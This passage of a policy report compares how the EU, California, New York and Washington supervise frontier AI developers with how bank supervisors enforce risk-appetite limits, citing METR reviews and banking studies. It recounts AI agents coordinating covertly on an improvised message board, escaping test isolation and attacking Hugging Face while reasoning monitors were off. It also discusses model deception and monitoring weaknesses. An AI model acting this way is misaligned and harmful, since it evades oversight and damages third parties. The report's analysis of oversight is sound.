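Both duties leave gaps. The code lets a company keep information about key decisions in different places and compile it only when the AI Office asks. By then, the company knows how those decisions turned out, which makes it tempting to leave out the ones that look bad. In the yearly assessment, a company that raises a limit before exceeding it has nothing to list, because it has followed its framework. It may also not have to list breaches of limits that appear only in an internal manual. At Silicon Valley Bank, the limit that mattered was in lower-level policy rather than in the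 board's statement.

### California's law and its memorandum with OpenAI

California can obtain information from all large frontier developers under Senate Bill 53, which has been in force since January 2026. It can also obtain information from OpenAI under the state's agreement with that company.

Under SB 53, a developer must report a critical safety incident to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. The law defines these incidents narrowly, and includes theft of a model's weights or loss of control over a model only if someone is hurt or killed. It also includes a model deceiving its developer to evade controls, if this shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe and happens outside a test meant to provoke such deception.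 Developers also report to the office, normally every three months, summarizing their assessments of catastrophic risk from models they use internally.

Under SB 53, only the attorney general can sue for penalties, which are at most $1 million per violation. The hypothetical developer takes in that much in about 22 minutes. The attorney general can subpoena documents during an investigation, but the law gives the state no routine right to read a developer's internal records. Developers that redact their published safety documents must keep the unredacted information for five years, which preserves it for an investigator.

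Developers must follow the frameworks they publish under the law, but they can choose which promises to put in them. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign group that opposed OpenAI's restructuring, compared the company's Preparedness Framework with its Frontier Governance Framework, which OpenAI wrote for legal compliance. Breaking the Frontier Governance Framework can lead to penalties. But the group found that it lacks the Preparedness Framework's promise to halt development at the Critical level, applies mainly to models released outside the company, and contains a weaker commitment on outside testing, under which OpenAI "may solicit and obtain input".

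Anthropic has a similar pair of documents. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports a complaint by the AI policy advocate Nathan Calvin that the company's "frontier compliance framework" is weaker than its Responsible Scaling Policy and has no binding provision on internal use. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, defended the document as necessary for flexibility. A company has a reason to promise less when a broken promise can lead to a lawsuit, but a supervisor who can penalise only breaches of the weaker document can do little to enforce the limits that matter most. The attorney general might argue that a broken promise in a voluntary policy was a misleading statement about risk, which SB 53 also forbids, but that would be harder to prove than a missed deadline.

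California obtained its other source of information when OpenAI restructured. The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) says senior members of OpenAI's business will be available to meet the attorney general's office every quarter, and more often if needed. Members of the nonprofit's Mission and Strategy Committee will be available twice a year. OpenAI agreed to work with the office on an agenda before these meetings and to provide timely information about its operations.

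The memorandum is much more specific about ownership than about safety. The nonprofit must give 21 days' written notice before it consents to a change of control, a change to the company's mission, a reduction in its own power to appoint directors, or a move of either headquarters out of California. The attorney general can request any information relevant to such a notice, hire experts to review the transaction, and charge the reasonable cost to the nonprofit. No similar clause lets the attorney general charge OpenAI for an expert review of its safety records.

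The attorney general receives advance notice of material changes to the Safety and Security Committee's authority, and a copy of the contract that gives the committee its approval right. This committee can halt a release, but the memorandum makes a different committee available for meetings. The attorney general can still put breaches on the agenda of a quarterly meeting, and a persistent official could learn a good deal this way. If OpenAI refused to answer, the dispute would go to the Superior Court in San Francisco, and the memorandum sets no fine.

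The state can also sue after something has gone wrong. California sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026 over the July break-in at Hugging Face, alleging that inadequate safeguards had made the break-in foreseeable, the Los Angeles Times reported. A court can order a company to produce internal records, but the state will get them long after the decisions they describe.

### New York's office inside a financial regulator

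New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It creates an oversight office inside the Department of Financial Services, which supervises the state's banks and insurers. Developers will have 72 hours to report a safety incident, compared with the usual 15 days in California. The state's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

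The office's location does not give it a bank examiner's powers. The act relies on published frameworks and incident reports, as California's does, and does not place anyone inside a developer. But the department already employs people who know how to check whether a firm reported a breach on time, and the office can issue rules. If its authority extends that far, a rule requiring developers to submit their breach records each quarter might be the quickest way to obtain them in the United States.

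### Voluntary arrangements in Washington

The federal arrangements are voluntary. Under an executive order of 2 June 2026, officials drew up a framework for testing advanced models. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google welcomed the order (Fortune, 2026). According to *The White House AI Framework Is Voluntary* (Goryachev, 2026), developers can submit a model up to 30 days before its public release. In return, the government promises confidentiality and protection for their intellectual property. Testing may show the government what a model can do, but it does not show whether the developer has exceeded a risk limit.

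Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chip maker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. The accord is closer to a bank's arrangements. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes its four layers. Internal controls monitor the models, an internal team checks the controls, an outside auditor or evaluator assesses whether they work, and an independent board committee receives reports from all three and makes sure problems get fixed.

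A bank supervisor would recognise nearly all of this arrangement, but it includes no supervisor. The accord creates no new regulatory requirements, although President Donald Trump called it morally binding. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed up part of the deal as "police yourselves". Trump was also considering a ten-person board to police AI safety but named no members, according to *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (The Straits Times, 2026).

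A federal law could also change the states' powers. Anthropic shared a draft bill with Congress that would override significant parts of state law. Mowshowitz thought the draft was stronger than a rival proposal in some ways, weaker in others, and not clearly better than passing no bill. If a federal law removed the reporting duties that states impose on developers without replacing them, supervisors would see less than they do now.

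### Incident reports are not breach records

None of these authorities requires a running log of limit breaches and overrides. The EU's code provides some of this information through its yearly list of departures from the framework, while the other authorities rely mainly on incident reports.

| Authority | What it receives automatically | What it can demand | Deadline for a first incident report | Main sanction |
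|---|---|---|---|---|
| European Commission | Frameworks, model reports and serious incidents, from signatories of the code | Documents, source code and access to the model | 2 to 15 days under the code | 3% of turnover or €15 million; recall of the model |
| California under SB 53 | Critical incidents; summaries of risk from internal use | Documents, by subpoena | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in danger | $1 million per violation |
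| California under the OpenAI memorandum | Notice of certain corporate changes | Regular meetings; documents about those changes | None | Court proceedings |
| New York from January 2027 | Safety incidents | Documents, by subpoena | 72 hours | $1 million, then $3 million |
| US government | Models that companies submit for testing | Nothing further under the accord | None | None |

The invented developer's ten breaches in a year ranged from failing filters to unmonitored AI agents. Probably none would count as a critical safety incident in California, because nobody was hurt and no model deceived its developer. The state could receive every report the law requires and still believe that the company had few problems that year.

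The AI Office might learn about all ten if the limits were part of the company's framework and the company was honest in its yearly assessment. But a list of departures and reasons need not include the date the company closed each breach. Without those dates, an official could not see how many limits the company had loosened just before a launch. An authority could get most of this missing information by asking every quarter for the company's full log, which a well-run developer would keep anyway.

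### What METR learned at Anthropic

Reviews by outside evaluators give some idea of how much a supervisor could learn from unpublished documents. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) examines Anthropic's claim that its models posed a low risk of causing a catastrophe by acting against the company's intentions. The reviewers, who work for the evaluation organisation METR, relied solely on Anthropic's internal version of the August report for this review, which they called relatively lightweight.

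Their best guess was that the risk had indeed been low in July, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, and less because of the company's safeguards or training. They judged the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and were not confident that its methods would reveal a higher risk if there was one. This matters for anyone who sets limits, because evidence that a model is safe due to its limited capabilities no longer applies once the company trains a more capable one.

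The internal report also contained examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version. These led the reviewers to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Someone who read only the public report would therefore have trusted one of the main safeguards too much, though the overall conclusion about risk stayed the same.

Anthropic could have vetoed the review or redacted any part of it, but did neither. After the company commented, Jurkovic and colleagues made small wording changes and clarifications but kept their conclusions. Anthropic deserves credit for this, but a supervisor could not work under such terms, because the company might veto the review that mattered most.

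Access has since improved. *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), published five days before the review, announced that Anthropic had started giving a METR team access like that of its own employees. The company said it could not publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help malicious actors and some is commercially sensitive. Evaluators could instead see the evidence and publish their reasoned conclusions.

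The first results appeared on 5 November. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. A supervisor would want to hear about such a disagreement at once, because crossing a threshold can change what a developer has to do.

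METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative, so the public could not check it. Anthropic said it wanted to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR kept the right to disclose that evidence had been redacted and whether its findings depended on it, and published a table of the important evidence that it could and could not discuss.

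Anthropic's reason for the redactions is serious, since details of how to speed up AI research could increase the danger being assessed. But readers have to take METR's word for much of the assessment, and METR noted that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. A public authority with legal access could read the same material in confidence and reach its own view. METR's published conclusions concern how dangerous the models were, while a supervisor of limits would have the separate job of checking who approved each exception and when.

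### What outsiders learned about OpenAI

Not For Private Gain relied almost entirely on public information when it assessed OpenAI's compliance with its restructuring agreements in September 2026. The group found some evidence that the safeguards work. Zico Kolter, who chairs the Safety and Security Committee, testified in the Musk v. Altman trial that the committee had twice formally requested that a model be delayed. Its requests for more data had held up models in many other cases, and Kolter said the company had not pushed back. Outsiders do not know which models these were or what worried the committee.

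They know even less about the committee's part in the Hugging Face break-in. Staff at OpenAI noticed in May that AI agents from supposedly separate test environments were exchanging messages on an improvised message board. On 27 June, responders connected suspicious activity to an evaluation but advised that stopping it "was not required". The agents crashed an internal server on 4 July. OpenAI repaired it and resumed its cybersecurity tests three days later. About 700 agents then took part in the attack on Hugging Face, and OpenAI took a week to realise that its own models were responsible. OpenAI has acknowledged that it did not run its monitors of the models' written reasoning on these evaluations.

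At least three events should have been logged well before the attack: the discovery of the message board, the decision on 27 June to let the evaluation continue, and the restart on 7 July. The entry for 27 June would record who made the decision, why, and whether anyone told the committee. An incident report filed after the break-in could omit all of this and still meet its deadline.

OpenAI says the committee is overseeing the investigation of the incident. Not For Private Gain doubts that the committee has the resources for this, because its members are part-time directors and the group found no public evidence of dedicated staff. The committee may have undisclosed staff, but OpenAI could easily settle the question by publishing the number of staff.

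The group also criticised OpenAI for improvising Astra's safeguards, although the company had already promised to update its framework. It complained too that Kolter was the only person who served solely on the nonprofit's board, but that stopped being true within weeks, when Paul Christiano joined. Christiano attends the commercial board's meetings as a non-voting observer, according to Stokel-Walker.

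The group had campaigned against the restructuring, so it was likely to read ambiguous evidence unfavourably. Its list of what the public cannot see is more persuasive than its suspicions because anyone can check it. OpenAI has not published the contract behind the committee's approval right, so outsiders cannot tell which decisions count as "safety and security". The attorney general should have a copy under the memorandum. The group wants OpenAI to answer such questions in the annual mission report that the agreements require, including when the committee delayed a release and how it learned of earlier incidents. Ellen Aprill, a tax law scholar, told Stokel-Walker that outsiders generally have this difficulty because companies don't have to make much about their governance public.

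### Stationing inspectors inside developers

Amodei has compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks, and called embedding them the key step in verifying any promise to slow down. A government could station its own inspectors at frontier developers, as some governments do at banks, and give them the right to read the log of breaches and overrides.

Speed is a strong reason to station inspectors on a developer's premises. OpenAI released Astra 27 days after announcing that it could not rule out Critical capabilities. If officials had met the company once a quarter on a date fixed in advance, the chance of a meeting within those 27 days would have been only about 30%. An inspector on the premises could have read the finding the next morning and asked that week who was setting the new safeguards. This would be useful even without a power of veto, because managers tend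 to prepare better reasons when they know someone will ask for them.

Inspectors would also understand the entries better. "Measure changed" may describe an honest correction or a manoeuvre like JPMorgan's, and someone reading a spreadsheet in Brussels or Sacramento would struggle to tell which. An inspector on site can talk to the engineer who objected and compare the entry with the test results. The withheld examples that changed the METR reviewers' opinion of Anthropic's monitoring suggest that such details matter.

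However, supervisors who share a building with a company's staff come to see problems as the staff do, and may hope to work there one day. In 2009, the finance professor David Beim reviewed how the Federal Reserve Bank of New York had supervised banks before the financial crisis and found that its staff had often been too deferential to them. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR already has this problem. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a research centre that also hosts some of them. An accountant with such close personal ties to a client might have to give up the audit.

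Gyges also objects that METR has too few staff, and that Anthropic can revoke whatever authority it grants. Anthropic says that evaluators should be independent and hold no equity in the companies they evaluate, which reduces financial conflicts of interest but doesn't address friendships. The objection about authority is stronger, and it supports using public inspectors, because a company cannot withdraw access that the law guarantees. Governments can reduce capture by rotating inspectors every few years, barring them from jobs at the companies they inspected, and having colleagues elsewhere recheck a sample of their work.

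Secrecy is harder to deal with because a developer's internal systems contain model weights, training methods and descriptions of successful attacks, and every additional person with access is another target for spies. A leak could do more damage than the breach under inspection. But inspectors do not need the weights to check the log, and they could read the most sensitive attachments on the company's own machines without taking copies.

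American law lets a bank show its supervisor privileged legal advice without losing the privilege against other people. AI developers have no equally clear protection, so a frank log entry shared with an inspector might later help someone who sues the company. Unless lawmakers extend the banking rule to AI developers, the companies will have a reason to keep candid remarks out of the log.

The shortage of experts limits some supervisory tasks more than others. Few people outside the companies can judge whether a test has underestimated a model's abilities, and those who can are expensive to hire. Checking a log takes more ordinary skills. Without knowing how to train a model, an inspector can establish that the committee's chair heard about a breach 41 days late, or that a limit went up four days before a launch. New York's financial regulator already has staff who do similar work at banks.

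A government could therefore begin by placing a few bank examiners at each developer, with a legal right to see the full log and the test results behind it. They could call in technical evaluators for questions they can't answer themselves. The examiners would need to report to an authority that can act on their findings. That authority should also set deadlines for its own staff to follow up a breach, because JPMorgan's examiners had the reports in January but didn't ask their questions until April.

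## Whether risk appetite frameworks have reduced risk at banks

Examiners can check whether a bank follows its risk appetite framework, but compliance does not show whether the framework makes the bank safer. Researchers have mostly studied that question indirectly, because banks' public filings show whether a bank has a chief risk officer or a risk committee but rarely show its full limits or its breaches. Most of the statistical evidence is therefore about the people who run a framework, and only a little is about risk appetite itself.

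### Strong risk management and smaller losses

The best-known study, *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk* (Ellul and Yerramilli, 2012), covers 72 listed American bank holding companies (the parent companies of banks), which together held 78% of the US banking system's assets at the end of 2007. It uses the companies' filings to build an index of how strong and independent their risk management was. The index reflects the chief risk officer's importance within the company and how well the board oversaw risk. The study then compares each company's index with its tail risk in the following year, for 1995 to 2010. It defines tail risk as the average fall in the company's share price on the worst 5% of trading days, about 12 or 13 days a year.

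On those days, the average company's shares fell by 4.7%. A company whose index was one standard deviation higher had 5.4% less tail risk, equivalent to a fall of about 4.4%. When the researchers compared each company only with itself in other years, the same increase in the index was associated with 13.2% less tail risk, equivalent to a fall of about 4.1%. These reductions are useful but too small to make a dangerous bank safe.

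Companies with a higher index in 2005 and 2006 also had fewer bad loans and higher profits during the crisis years of 2007 and 2008. Their tail risk was 10.6% lower for each standard deviation increase in the index. Ellul and Yerramilli advised caution about the size of these crisis effects because the comparison could not account for unobserved differences between companies. Companies with strong risk management also seemed to hold fewer risky mortgage securities, but the link was no longer statistically significant when the researchers controlled more flexibly for company size.

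The main difficulty is that a cautious bank may both appoint a powerful risk officer and make safer loans, even if the officer changes nothing. Banks that had high tail risk in 1998, the year of Russia's financial crisis, had weaker risk management over the next decade and did not strengthen it more than other banks did. This suggests that a fairly fixed attitude to risk influenced both their risk-taking and their risk management.

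Comparing a bank with itself over time removes the influence of traits that stay constant, but a bank's attitude to risk can change with its chief executive. Bushman, Davidson and colleagues (2017) found that the same index fell after a chief executive they classed as materialistic replaced one they did not. Such a chief executive could weaken the risk officer and approve riskier loans in the same year. Ellul and Yerramilli thought that strong risk management does restrain risk, but that changing attitudes probably also affect both risk management and risk. Their further tests suggested that changing attitudes could not explain the whole link between the two.

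The index does not measure whether a board has a risk appetite statement. Gontarek and Belghitar (2018) came closer by studying board-level risk appetite practice at American bank holding companies after the crisis, and found that it was associated with better performance and lower risk. This is the most direct evidence that risk appetite practice helps, but it has the same weakness, since well-run banks are probably quicker to adopt good practice.

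### What happened when the law required risk committees

A legal requirement allows a better test because it also affects banks that would not have changed voluntarily. The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 required listed bank holding companies with at least $10 billion of assets to have a board risk committee. Rules under the act required those with at least $50 billion to have a chief risk officer.

*Causal Impact of Risk Oversight Functions on Bank Risk* (Balasubramanyan, Daniel and colleagues, 2019) used data on 94 banks from 2005 to 2015. It compared 14 large banks that had no suitable risk committee when the law passed with 38 that already had one. If committees reduce risk, risk should have fallen more at the 14 banks that had to create one. The study measured risk mainly by how much share prices moved from day to day. Risk fell in both groups, and slightly more at the banks that already had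 a committee, but the difference was not statistically significant. A comparison of banks just above and just below the $10 billion threshold also found no effect.

Unexpectedly, share-price volatility at the four banks that had to appoint a chief risk officer rose relative to the other banks, by 23% of its typical level. But four banks is a very small sample, and the result disappeared when the researchers left out 2008 and 2009. *Impact of risk oversight functions on bank risk*, the journal version, again found no evidence that either requirement affected risk.

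This design deals with selection much better than earlier studies did, but it could easily miss an effect as small as 5% because so few banks had to change. The two groups also differed before the law passed. Banks that already had a committee had become much riskier during the crisis, so their risk had further to fall. Balasubramanyan and colleagues suggest that some banks may have created a committee without giving it any power, while others may have monitored risk more closely and then decided to take more of it.

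*Why Do Bank Boards Have Risk Committees?* (Stulz, Tompkins and colleagues, 2026) supports part of this explanation. The study also found that banks forced to adopt a risk committee did not become less risky. Banks that had set one up voluntarily had lower tail risk, although their share prices were more volatile overall. The benefits were clearest at banks whose committee members had more expertise in risk, which had fewer impaired assets and earned better returns for the risk they took. Selection could again explain the difference, but the results at least suggest that a committee needs willing and knowledgeable members.

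The researchers did not expect a good committee to always reduce risk. A board that trusts its measurements may reasonably take more risk if the bank is well paid for it. That may suit a bank's shareholders, but at an AI developer it would be bad for the outsiders who would bear most of the harm from a catastrophe. The usual measure of risk in these studies also leaves out harm to outsiders, because it is based on share prices, which reflect the losses that shareholders expect to bear.

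Chronopoulos, Wilson and Yilmaz (2023) studied outside supervision instead. In 2018, Congress relaxed the oversight of some large bank holding companies. Between early 2015 and early 2020, the affected companies became riskier and posed more danger to the financial system. Their profits and market valuations also rose, while their compliance costs fell. The law changed several rules at once, so the study cannot show which ones mattered. But it suggests that supervisors had been limiting risks that the banks' owners were happy to take.

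### What supervisors found in practice

Supervisors' reviews show how banks adopted frameworks, but not whether those banks later lost less. When the Senior Supervisors Group reported in 2010, most statements were too new to have been through a downturn. The Financial Stability Board's February 2013 review found the most progress in the regions the crisis had hit hardest, and suggested that firms may have acted more to regain the market's confidence than to satisfy regulators. If so, the banks with the newest frameworks were often those with the worst recent losses, and simply comparing banks with and without frameworks would be misleading.

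In 2015, the European Central Bank reviewed governance and risk appetite at more than a hundred large euro-area banks. In a 2016 statement, it said most of them had room for improvement. In 2025, it replaced that statement with a guide on governance and risk culture, the habits and attitudes that affect how staff treat risk. It widened the subject to include culture because the earlier reviews had shown that a bank can have an approved framework that does little to change its staff's decisions.

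Risk appetite frameworks are now normal at large banks. The Risk Management Association's *Learnings From Risk Appetite’s Evolution and Ideas for the Path Forward* draws on a working group that included nearly all American banks with more than $250 billion of assets. It describes the risk appetite statement as a kind of covenant between board and management. ProSight's *Appetite for Instruction* reports that the group's numerical measures mostly concern credit risk and operational risk, such as failed systems and fraud.

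Some boards pay little attention to their risk appetite statements. In a 2024 survey by the trade publication Bank Director, 40% of directors said their board reviewed the bank's risk appetite yearly and a third said quarterly, but 12% said it never did. Yet 92% thought their board was at least somewhat effective at setting the risk appetite. The other 8% could make up at most two-thirds of the directors whose boards never reviewed it, so at least about a third of that group must have considered their board effective. Directors' confidence is therefore weak evidence that a framework works.

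### The criticism that risk appetite is a paper exercise

Michael Power, an accounting scholar at the London School of Economics, made the best-known criticism in *The Risk Management of Nothing* (2009). Power objected to treating a company's risk appetite as a single setting, like the temperature on a thermostat. In practice, traders, managers and directors want different amounts of risk, and what the company does depends on how they argue and bargain. A number approved once a year can hide these disagreements.

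Power's second objection was that companies come to manage what an auditor can check. Staff produce policies, signatures and records that show they followed a process, and producing these can become more important than asking whether the company is in danger. His third objection was that each company looks mainly at its own risks and misses those that spread between companies. This objection applies closely to AI developers that rely on marginal risk.

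Banks' filings give the second objection some support. Balasubramanyan and colleagues found that the average number of times banks used the word "risk" in their filings rose from 170 in 2005 to 322 in 2015. But the requirement to have a risk committee had no measurable effect on risk.

In response to the Financial Stability Board's draft principles of July 2013, banks and their trade associations raised a related concern that detailed, uniform requirements would leave them too little room to fit a framework to their own business. The Board kept the final text general, which partly met the objection but also made it easier for banks to comply only on paper.

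The complaint has some merit. Stulz and colleagues interviewed the chairs of 14 banks' risk committees, who said legally required tasks took up much of their agendas and left less time for monitoring. But the chairs also described questioning managers and dealing directly with senior risk staff, which weakens Power's argument. The researchers concluded that these committees did more than rubber-stamp proposals. This is only moderate evidence, because chairs have an obvious reason to describe their committees as active.

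A better reply to Power is that records are more useful than he suggests. Investigators could reconstruct how Credit Suisse and JPMorgan had tolerated breaches only because the banks had recorded them. But the failures also support Power, because the paperwork did not make anyone act. The risk officer's authority seems to be what matters, and Ellul and Yerramilli tried to measure something close to it. Formal rights such as a veto may be only a small part of that authority. Risk.net's *Risk appetite* describes a benchmarking study of enterprise risk in which formal veto rights were concentrated among the largest lenders, and banks used them only as a last resort.

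### Checking predictions every trading day

Banks can test part of their risk measurement quickly. Each day, a bank's model estimates a loss that its trading portfolio should exceed on only one day in a hundred. Under the Basel Committee's traffic-light test, staff count how many times losses exceeded the estimate over 250 trading days, about a year. If the model is accurate, this should happen two or three times. Up to four times is green. Five to nine is yellow and can require the bank to hold more capital. Ten or more is red, which means that supervisors presume the model is faulty.

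The test catches large errors fairly well. If losses exceed the estimate on an average of three days in a hundred, the model will leave the green zone in about 87% of years. An accurate model will leave it by chance in about 11% of years, so a yellow result should prompt an investigation before anyone concludes that the model is wrong.

Daily results are much weaker evidence about extreme losses. The invented bank's board set its appetite using a loss expected once in 25 years. By the rule of three, the bank would need 75 years without such a loss to be 95% confident that it happens no more than once in 25 years. Banks therefore use the daily test to check whether a model handles ordinary bad days, and have to hope that it also handles much worse ones.

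The AI developer in the worked example would find it far harder to confirm from experience that it is within its limit. Its limit for biological weapons is a 1 in 2,500 chance of a mass-casualty event each year, and confirming that would take 7,500 years without such an event.

Frequent minor safeguard failures are the closest substitute for a bank's daily losses. Suppose a developer predicts from tests that a filter will miss 2% of forbidden requests, and a slower, more thorough check finds 5,000 forbidden requests in a week's traffic. The developer should expect about 100 misses, and chance alone would rarely move the count by more than 20. If staff find 160, they know within a week that the tests underestimated the miss rate or that users have found a new way around the filter.

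This routine would be valuable, and a developer could report the results to its board much as a bank does. But the count leaves out anything the slower check also misses. Most ordinary users who ask for forbidden help are also probably less skilled and persistent than the two groups a year that the limit is meant to stop. Neither the weekly count nor the developer's safeguard tests can detect an error in the estimate of how often an unimpeded attempt succeeds.

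### How far the evidence carries over to AI developers

The banking studies describe frameworks that operate under conditions most AI developers do not share.

| Condition | Banks | Frontier AI developers |
|---|---|---|
| Frequent checks of predictions | Every trading day | Partial: minor safeguard failures |
| Capital that absorbs errors | Required by regulators | Lacking for catastrophes |
| Long loss histories | Decades of defaults and market falls | Lacking: a few near misses |
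| Many comparable peers | Dozens of large banks | Lacking: about a dozen companies with frameworks |
| Supervisors with sanctions | Continuous examination and penalties | Partial: fines, but no continuous examination |

Capital lets a bank survive its mistakes. If a very bad year costs the invented bank $2.7 billion, 50% more than the $1.8 billion it estimated, it still meets its capital requirement. An AI developer can pay for minor harm in a similar way, but it has no risk capacity that could absorb an epidemic. It can set stricter limits to leave room for error, which makes a catastrophe less likely but doesn't reduce the damage if one happens.

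A long loss history helps a bank choose its limits. *Why bank boards should set risk appetites* (World Economic Forum, 2014) reports that 76% of 53 banks surveyed across 27 countries used some estimate of extreme future losses as a core measure of risk appetite. Banks can base such estimates on past recessions and market crashes, though the next one may be worse. AI developers can use near misses such as the Hugging Face break-in to find weak controls, but there have been too few to estimate how often a catastrophe would follow. This evidence also goes out of date quickly, because a new model may have abilities that its predecessors lacked, whereas mortgages work much as they did twenty years ago.

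With so few frontier AI developers to compare, it is hard to learn whether safety frameworks work. Researchers struggled to detect an effect among 94 banks, and only twelve companies had frameworks for SaferAI to score in 2025. If a few developers adopted strict limits and had no catastrophe for ten years, this would prove very little, since developers without limits would probably have had none either. Companies could learn more by running the same safeguard tests and sharing their failures, which would give them hundreds of comparable results a year. Boards could then at least see whether developers with strict limits have fewer minor failures.

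Of these conditions, supervision is the easiest for governments to provide, and the results of Chronopoulos and colleagues suggest that it matters. The European Union and some American states can already fine AI developers, but none of them examines developers continuously, as bank supervisors examine banks. The timing of penalties also matters. In 1997, the economists Paul Kupiec and James O'Brien proposed that a bank should commit in advance to a maximum loss, hold that much capital and pay a penalty if it lost more. Regulators did not pursue the idea, largely because they could not credibly punish a bank that had already failed, according to the World Economic Forum.

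The same objection is stronger for AI, since no fine on a bankrupt developer could compensate the victims of a pandemic. A penalty would have to apply when the developer exceeds its limit, while it still has money and before anyone is hurt. That requires a limit the developer cannot loosen on its own, and no supervisor has yet set or approved one.
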